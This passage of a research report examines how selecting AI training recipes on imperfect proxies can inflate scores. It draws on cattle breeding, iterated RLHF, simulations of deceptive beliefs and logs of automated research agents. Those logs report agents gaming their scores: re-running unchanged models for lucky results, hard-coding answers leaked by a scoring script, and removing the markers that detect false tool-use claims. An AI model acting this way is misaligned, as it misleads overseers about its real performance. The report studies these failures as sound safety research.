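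Singh and colleagues also varied the share of Arena data in a model's training mix. Raising it from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is mostly a gain in $F$, because it should carry over to new questions of the same kind. Singh and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to Arena instead of general improvement, but the win rates alone cannot establish that, because the training may also have made the model more useful elsewhere. Most of the team worked at Cohere or its research lab, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that some team members had submitted models.

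The reassuring results from 2019 therefore suggest only that people can reuse a large test for years without overfitting badly to its items. Kaggle's private scores share any flaw in what the public scores measure, so comparing the two would not reveal that a test measured the wrong thing.

### Milk yield and fertility

Dairy breeding is a well-documented case of selecting on an incomplete measure. Milk yield is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it leaves out much of what farmers need from a herd.

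*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms between 1964 and 2004. The time cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days over the same period, and both increases were nearly linear.

Selection for milk, not changes in feed or housing, caused the decline in fertility. Starting in 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected group of Holsteins under the same conditions as a group it bred for milk. The unselected group's yield and fertility did not change, while the selected group followed the national trends. The equivalent for AI would be a second lineage whose developers accepted edits without looking at the score. Comparing the two lineages would separate the effect of selection from the effect of accumulating edits.

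The correlation behind the decline is weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* gives a US estimate of −0.18 for the genetic correlation between protein yield, a closely related trait, and the rate at which cows become pregnant. Inherited differences explain only about 4% of the variation in that rate, so a breeder looking at individual cows could easily miss the pattern. The national trend was smooth because random effects average out over a large breeding population, which doesn't happen in a single recipe lineage. In such a lineage, with the same correlation and best-of-10 selection, the systematic loss would take 13 generations to become as large as random drift.

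US breeders also had no official genetic evaluation of pregnancy rate until 2003. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, many had assumed that better management would make up for any genetic loss of fertility, but it did not. AI developers make a similar assumption if they select for capability and expect later safety training to repair the side effects.

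The damage was at least partly reversible. Denmark, Finland and Sweden added fertility to their selection criteria in 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for Holstein bulls there has since improved. Ma and colleagues estimate that selection affected about 40% of the US Holstein genome, but they found no gene variant that selection had made universal. The alternatives were still in the population, so breeders could select for them.

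Fertility scores are also proxies. US breeders rely heavily on the daughter pregnancy rate, which measures how quickly a bull's daughters become pregnant. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* explains that a cow can do well on this measure because she needs fewer inseminations, or because she shows strong signs of being in heat, which makes farmers more likely to inseminate her. A farm that detects heat by other means would gain little from cows that show stronger signs.

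### Four rounds with retrained reward models

Language-model developers can replace a proxy much faster than cattle breeders can. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effects of doing so repeatedly. The optimized model had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for human judges.

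In each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on these choices, then optimized the model against it with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds of each method, usually with eight random seeds.

When each round restarted from the base model and all the comparisons were pooled, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative, but by the fourth round they stayed positive at similar divergences. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method tested. At high KL, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again in every round, which the averages did not fully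 show.

Training each proxy on the pooled comparisons from every round so far worked best. But this gave the fourth proxy up to four times as much data as the first, so the result does not isolate the effect of the new answers. Proxies trained only on the latest round's comparisons are a better test of that effect. Models optimized against these proxies also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh comparisons helped even when their number did not grow. Keeping the old comparisons helped further. Averaging the old and new reward models did not improve on using the newest one alone, at least at the smaller proxy size.

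### What the next round inherits

Wolf and colleagues also varied the starting model for each round. They restarted from the base model, continued from the previous round's final model, or blended the previous round's starting and final weights.

Restarting from the base model each round was the most reliable method. Models that continued from their predecessors overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Models that restarted improved in every round, even though their proxies used the same mixture of old and new comparisons, so the damage came from inheriting the weights. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety, because a model's answers become very similar after prolonged optimization and reinforcement learning then has few better ones to reinforce. Blending worked better on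 average but could not rescue the worst runs.

The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated rounds assumes that every round continues from the last and that the gains add up. These results fit it poorly, because the method closest to that assumption did worst. They don't refute it, since the formula also predicts losses when each round runs far past its peak, as 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty evidently did. Stopping each round earlier might have produced a model good enough for the next round to start from.

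Autoresearch resembles restarting in that it trains every candidate from scratch, but the accepted edits stay in the code. If an edit exploited the old proxy, replacing the proxy would not remove the edit, because the loop tests only new edits. The developer would have to remove each old edit in turn and measure the result on the new proxy. For a lineage with 20 accepted edits, this would take about 20 extra training runs, or more if the scores are noisy or the edits depend on one another. This is still far easier than finding and removing an unwanted behavior from a model's weights.

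Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that similar failures in several descendants do not by themselves show that one model passed the failure to the next, because the descendants might all have learned it from the same flawed data or evaluator. Restarting from the base model with everything else unchanged is a good way to distinguish these explanations.

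The main limitation of Wolf and colleagues' experiment for this report is that it had no accept-or-reject step. Each round was a reinforcement learning run whose result went forward regardless of its score. The experiment is good evidence about inheritance and refreshed proxies, but little evidence about how much optimization pressure selection among recipes exerts.

### A simulated population under selection

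*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates the selection step itself. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs" rather than a neural network. Each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much real value it has. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but has negative value. In every generation, a model with test score $F$ reproduces with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

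The correlation between test scores and value had the largest effect. As it rose from 0 to 1, the final average value rose from −0.03 to 0.40, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. The final test scores were always between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator could not have used them alone to tell the best populations from the worst.

Selection strength had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which varied only from 19% to 21% across the values Eicher tried. Offspring in this version were exact copies of their parents, so stronger selection only made the population converge faster on models it already contained.

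Mutation changed this by replacing some inherited beliefs with random new ones. At $\beta = 15$, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. Despite the higher scores, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 15 with mutation slightly lowered the final average value, from −0.058 to −0.083. Recipe selection is closer to the version with mutation, because each generation tests new edits.

In simulations with three clusters of beliefs (benign, neutral and deceptive), deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs. These percentages count different things. The 32% includes any belief that looks good and has negative value, whichever cluster it came from, and the neutral cluster's average value is only 0.1. Suppose the other two clusters supply equal shares of the remaining beliefs, and a belief's apparent goodness and its value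 vary independently within each cluster, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1. Then roughly 23% to 26% of beliefs already counted as deceptive at the start, so the increase to 32% would be much smaller than threefold.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the final value by 0.06. Making the evaluator gradually better at recognizing value cut the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with mutation worked best, raising the final value by 0.12 and cutting the deceptive share by 9 percentage points, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

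The simulation also applies its remedy by simply increasing the correlation between judgment and value, but finding a way to do that is most of the difficulty in practice. The beliefs in Eicher's simulation have fixed values that add up, whereas real traits interact. The simulation shows that a test score can rise while value falls, but its percentages should not be applied to real models.

### Misalignment without selection

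Safety can also decline over many rounds when nobody selects for anything related to safety. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied *self-distillation*, in which the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher gets extra text, and the student learns to give the teacher's answers without it.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, two open models, initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was an innocuous cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Each updated model became the teacher for the next update.

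In the version where the student learned from answers the teacher had written, with "Excellent" as the cue, Qwen3's compliance with the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark rose from 31% to 97%. This took six training passes through the 20 requests, or 120 updates. Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 94% in 80 updates. Both models kept their scores on tests of grade-school mathematics and instruction-following, so a developer who tracked only those abilities would not have noticed the change. Compliance rose more in larger Qwen3 models.

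Recursion was essential, because compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout. They suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. The student would learn that change, and when it became the teacher and was given the cue again, the probabilities would move a little further in the same direction. If so, the effect accumulates over rounds even without selection.

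The setting was unusual, and the reported figures are close to the worst the researchers could find. For each setting, they reported the checkpoint with the highest combined score on two measures of harmfulness, after excluding models that had started producing nonsense. Randomly generated harmless prompts caused no misalignment, and neither did the cue "Do not help with my request". But the effect did not depend on one odd cue. Qwen3's compliance still reached 64% with feedback from a simulated user who accepted refusals, and 83% with harmless prompts that the researchers selected by searching for ones likely to cause the problem.

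Accept-or-reject selection on a safety score might have stopped this, depending on which model the developer used for comparison. Qwen3's compliance rose by an average of about 0.55 percentage points per update, while repeated tests of the unchanged model had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A developer who compared each model only with the one before it would often have dismissed the rise as noise and accepted the update. At the same average pace, a developer who compared against the original model would have seen a rise of about 5.5 points after ten updates, well outside the noise.

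## What the logs of automated research loops show

The calculations so far needed values for the number of candidates per accepted change, the noise in the scores, the similarity of the ideas, and how well gains carry over to tests that weren't used for selection. Logs of automated research loops now provide some of these values. Nearly all the logs date from 2026, and most cover a few days' work on small models within one project. They therefore describe the small loop of recipe edits much better than the large loop of released models.

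### Candidates per accepted change

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) contains one of the longest logs. Over about ten weeks, one agent made roughly 100 changes to an unusual image-recognition network. It tested them one at a time and kept only those that beat the current best. On the small CIFAR-10 image test, it kept nine of its first 13 changes but only six of the next 29. Later, with a larger network on the much harder ImageNet, it kept two of 18.

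The same decline appears in the logs of an automated research system built to search for better machine-learning models (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *AutoSOTA*). *Rehearse* (2026) analysed those logs and found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations, compared with 43% from the sixth onward. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If failed changes count as zero gain, because the loop discards them, the expected gain per experiment fell about twentyfold.

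Some loops reject few changes. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the production task of working out from a noisy transcript which verses of the Quran a person had recited. Each agent did three runs, starting from an empty program. Claude Code kept 30 of its 38 changes and Codex kept 59 of 68, since almost any sensible edit improves an empty program.

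The table converts these rates into selection intensity with the breeders' formula for a fixed bar, assuming normally distributed effects.

| Log and stage | Share that helped | Candidates per helpful change | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse detection, Codex | 87% | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Verse detection, Claude Code | 79% | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| AutoSOTA, iterations 1–2 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| AutoSOTA, iteration 6 onward | 43% | 2.3 | 0.91 |
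| Image network, first 13 changes | 69% | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| Image network, next 29 changes | 21% | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Image network on ImageNet | 11% | 9 | 1.7 |

Selection was less strict in all of these than in Karpathy's two-day run, where the figure was 2.29. As a loop matures, selection gets stricter because the agent needs more attempts to find each improvement. The improvements also get smaller. In the image log, a side effect correlated with the score would have built up almost three times as fast per accepted change after the first 13 changes as during them, while the loop made much less progress.

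Real gains are also far more uneven than a normal distribution implies. The image agent's first accepted change, which added a standard component to each block of the network, produced 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points the agent gained on CIFAR-10. The number of generations in a lineage is therefore a poor predictor of how much its score has changed.

The long plateau on CIFAR-10 ended after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change code as well as settings. It then kept 38% of its changes. Because the researchers altered several things at once, it isn't clear from the log which one helped, but the recovery fits the idea that loops stall when they run out of useful changes to try.

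Counts of experiments also leave out the selection an agent applies before running anything, such as when it thinks of five ideas and runs only the most promising one. *Rehearse* tested how well a language model could predict which of two changes would improve the score. When the model gave a verdict, it was right 82.8% of the time early in a search and 56.9% of the time after many successful changes. Giving it a memory of similar past attempts raised the later figure to 83.5%.

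### Luck in the winning score

The largest set of logs comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and a colleague. It used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to make small open models behave better. Each team worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). The methods the agents tested were complete training programs, each limited to about 30 minutes on one processor.

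A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

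The teams tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure, typically about 150. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues caution that the winner's curse applies to the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good, the top score could overstate its method's true performance by as much as 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

Whole searches are noisy too. When the researchers removed parts of the set-up for sycophancy, such as the forum where agents shared results, the final scores ranged from 17% to 29%. But scores varied more between repeats of the same search than between these versions, so it is hard to tell from a single run of each which parts matter.

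Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. The researchers' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved re-running an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Amazon team, describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book-recommendation system. In one part, the score was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six suggestions. The hand-tuned baseline scored 3.79%. The agents' best model scored 6.90% on its best evaluation date but averaged 6.18% over 11 dates. About a quarter of its gain over the baseline on the best date therefore came from the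 choice of date, but the rest is far too large to be luck.

Repeated selection on a small test is harder to trust. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026), a company paper, reports about 5,000 configurations of a classifier for unsafe videos, all scored on the same 592 videos. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe videos, rose from 95.0% with the old hand-written rules to 98.5%. Russo and Zou's limit on the inflation from choosing one of 5,000 candidates on a test this size is about 9 points, so it does not rule out luck as the source of the whole 3.5-point gain. The records from ImageNet and Kaggle suggest that the actual inflation was much smaller. Kim and Park found no overfitting in further checks, but those checks reused the same videos. They acknowledge the risk and recommend a separate test set for final results.

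Their last improvement shows how little a late gain can mean. Between the seventh and eighth versions, balanced accuracy rose from 98.49% to 98.51%. The new version caught one more unsafe video but wrongly flagged two more safe ones, so total mistakes rose from 11 to 12. It caught every unsafe video, but their counts imply that there were only about 190. A classifier that misses 1.5% of unsafe videos would catch all 190 about one time in 18, and selecting among thousands of configurations makes such a result more likely.

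### Ideas that resemble one another

Agents tend to converge on a few approaches, which makes the effective number of candidates smaller than the number of experiments. In the August study, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used direct preference optimization or a related method.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this in the jailbreak task by giving each of a team's five agents a different idea from human researchers. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if a team used all eight equally. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to using about 1.3 families equally.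 Methods from one family can have very different effects, so entropy is only an indirect guide to effective N.

It is unclear whether more variety would help. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic saw the same narrowing in a team of nine agents that chose their own directions. In their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, giving each agent a different, loosely described direction prevented the narrowing and led to faster progress and a higher final score. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from their five human ideas, and across the ten failures, teams that explored more broadly did not score better. The result from Chen and colleagues deserves more weight because their jailbreak comparison used seven runs per condition, while the earlier study used one team per condition, although the tasks and models also differed.

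Agents also repeat themselves. At Amazon, an agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times across several runs, although its instructions listed this as a failed approach not to be retried. After its main success on ImageNet, the image agent tried five variations on that change in a row, and all failed. It did this even though it kept recommending a different kind of design in its own notes. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-discard rule, which rewards small, safe edits and never returns to an abandoned branch. Their explanation is plausible, but they studied only one agent under one rule.

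### Pressure from what the agent reads

The score in the verse-detection task was an error rate, and an empty program scored 2.0. Codex's programs averaged 0.007 and Claude Code's 0.078. Much of Codex's lead came from memorization. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. This first study had no hidden recordings, and the scoring script printed the correct answer whenever a program made a mistake.

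The run with 41 verse numbers tested 22 changes and rejected only one. Its keep-or-discard decisions could carry at most 22 bits of information, but choosing 41 verses from the 6,236 in the Quran can take more than 500. The agent put a great deal of optimization pressure on the score by reading the answers, while the acceptance rule added very little. Judged only by its counts of accepted and rejected changes, this run would have looked like one of the safest.

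Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four changes. They hid 40% of the recordings, told the agents that they had done so, stopped printing the correct answers and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorized verse numbers. Because they made all four changes together, the researchers can't tell which one mattered most.

Two of the three Codex runs still lowered their score on the visible recordings to below 0.01. On the hidden recordings, Codex averaged 0.085 for identifying the verses and splitting the transcript, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. The extra tuning did not improve Codex's results on new recordings, but it did not make them worse than Claude Code's. But one Codex program mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which added 0.5 to its full score. The hidden set has only two recordings of ordinary speech, so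 this mistake is weak evidence of a real difference between the agents.

Wen and colleagues observed a wider range of shortcuts. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation, which is accept-or-reject selection acting largely on noise. Others found patterns in the math and coding datasets that let them identify correct answers without doing the intended work. A limit on scored submissions stopped the cheating only when it was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept cheating.

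The researchers had deliberately made the separate test data for math and coding different from the training data, but the dataset patterns also held there, so methods that exploited them still scored well.

An agent that can change how it is scored can raise its score even more easily without getting better at the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of its descendants, any of which can become the parent of a new version. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have used its tools. One descendant got a high score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, although the researchers had instructed it not to. Under strict accept-or-reject selection, every later version would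 have descended from that one.

### Transfer to unseen tests

The August study provides the best evidence that gains from selection can be real. For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. If the methods had done nothing useful, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

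The researchers then used hidden-benchmark scores to pick one of the leading methods and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge rates the responses. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This success seems to depend on climbing several benchmarks at once. In another experiment, a team climbed a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the other two benchmarks used for climbing in the main experiment, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. It also closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so transfer from a single benchmark was erratic.

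A larger version of this test used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team optimizing for a different proxy benchmark. The median agent's best method closed about 70% of the gap on its team's benchmark in one team, about 80% in another, and 24% in the third. To measure gains on the target, the researchers then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks not used to develop it. Its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

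Even with several benchmarks, audit scores eventually stopped improving much as methods rose on the leaderboard. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
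| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle-ranked method. For deception, the small difference between the middle-ranked and top-ranked methods is within the margin of error, so results seem to plateau rather than decline as they do in overoptimization experiments. The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model significantly worse in the audit.

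The paper offers three possible explanations for the plateau. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may already be about as safe as this amount of training can make them, or returns may be steady but diminishing. Luck probably also contributes, because it accounts for more of a score at the top of a leaderboard than in the middle. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations.

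### Harm that a passing score hides

All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, such as a required word count or format. Five of them lowered accuracy on this skill by 9.5 to 12 points. The evaluator accepted them because, with only 200 test items, a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as clear damage. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Checking each generation only against the previous one would let such losses accumulate.

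These figures cover only the winning methods, so they do not show whether selection favored methods that weaken instruction-following or whether this kind of training nearly always weakens it. Better selection would help in the first case, but in the second the agents would need to propose different methods.

In another experiment in the August study, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten kinds of safety at once. The top version scored 48.0. Selection by score alone would have kept it, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6, and every version that scored higher failed the same check. The pattern was the same with a 72-billion-parameter model.

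In both cases the winning version only just passed the check on refusals. Selection had pushed the models to the limit, so how much helpfulness they lost depended on where the limit was set. A developer who adds such a check should expect the winning version to end up close to the limit, and should set the limit at a level of harm they would accept.

An average score can also hide damage to one region. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), agents worked to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts wildfires. Two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference well within the noise, but the first lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. A rule that accepts the highest overall score would have chosen the first, whereas a separate language model that reviewed the regional results chose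 the second.

Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean instance and don't estimate how often it happens. It could be common near the end of a search, when most candidates have almost the same score. With an acceptance margin larger than the noise, these two would have counted as tied, and the regional results would have decided between them.

The second part of Amazon's system grouped books into clusters, and the agent's score measured how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent raised the score by creating more and finer clusters, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Over 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met their requirements for similarity, genre and cluster size all at once. It also never questioned the score, and people had to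 notice the flaw between runs.

### Larger models and longer lineages

A change that helps a small model can hurt a larger one. The image agent had switched off three common training techniques because the network did better on CIFAR-10 without them. When the researchers switched to a network about four times as large and to CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, all three techniques helped.

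| Technique | Gain from switching it off, small network | Loss from leaving it off, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images | 0.68 points | 0.77 points |
| Softening the correct labels | 0.13 points | 0.30 points |
| Randomly skipping layers | 0.46 points | 0.60 points |

If the effects are additive, the three decisions gained about 1.3 points on the small task and would have lost about 1.7 on the larger one. The smallest of these differences could be noise, and the dataset changed along with the network, so size alone may not explain the reversals. The agent re-tested its old settings only after a person told it to.

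Wen and colleagues also tried to move a result to a production model. Their agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model's imperfect labels train a stronger model. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

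The agents could submit to the test as often as they liked, so the researchers describe it as effectively a validation set. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The best idea worked on both math and coding problems, while the other worked only on math. The researchers then applied a different idea, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

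This was a single attempt with an idea that was not the agents' best, and Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough for the method to work. Still, it is the most direct test in these logs of transfer to a production model, and almost none of the gain remained.

A trial in the August study, in which one model trained a slightly more capable successor, comes closest to the large loop. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The 65% figure overstates how well the agent did by comparison, because it is the agent's best result on the same audit it was trying to improve on. Chen and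 colleagues also did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real successor would probably undergo.

Even this trial covers only one generation. In the main experiments, every method started from the same untrained model, so agents passed on code and ideas but no weights. Those logs therefore provide no evidence on whether flaws build up when each model inherits the previous model's weights.

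The most useful missing number is the correlation between the proxy and the target. Agents have already produced the models needed to estimate it. Running the hidden benchmark on the models from all 150 or so methods for one alignment failure, including the rejected methods, would estimate the correlation with a standard error of about 0.08.
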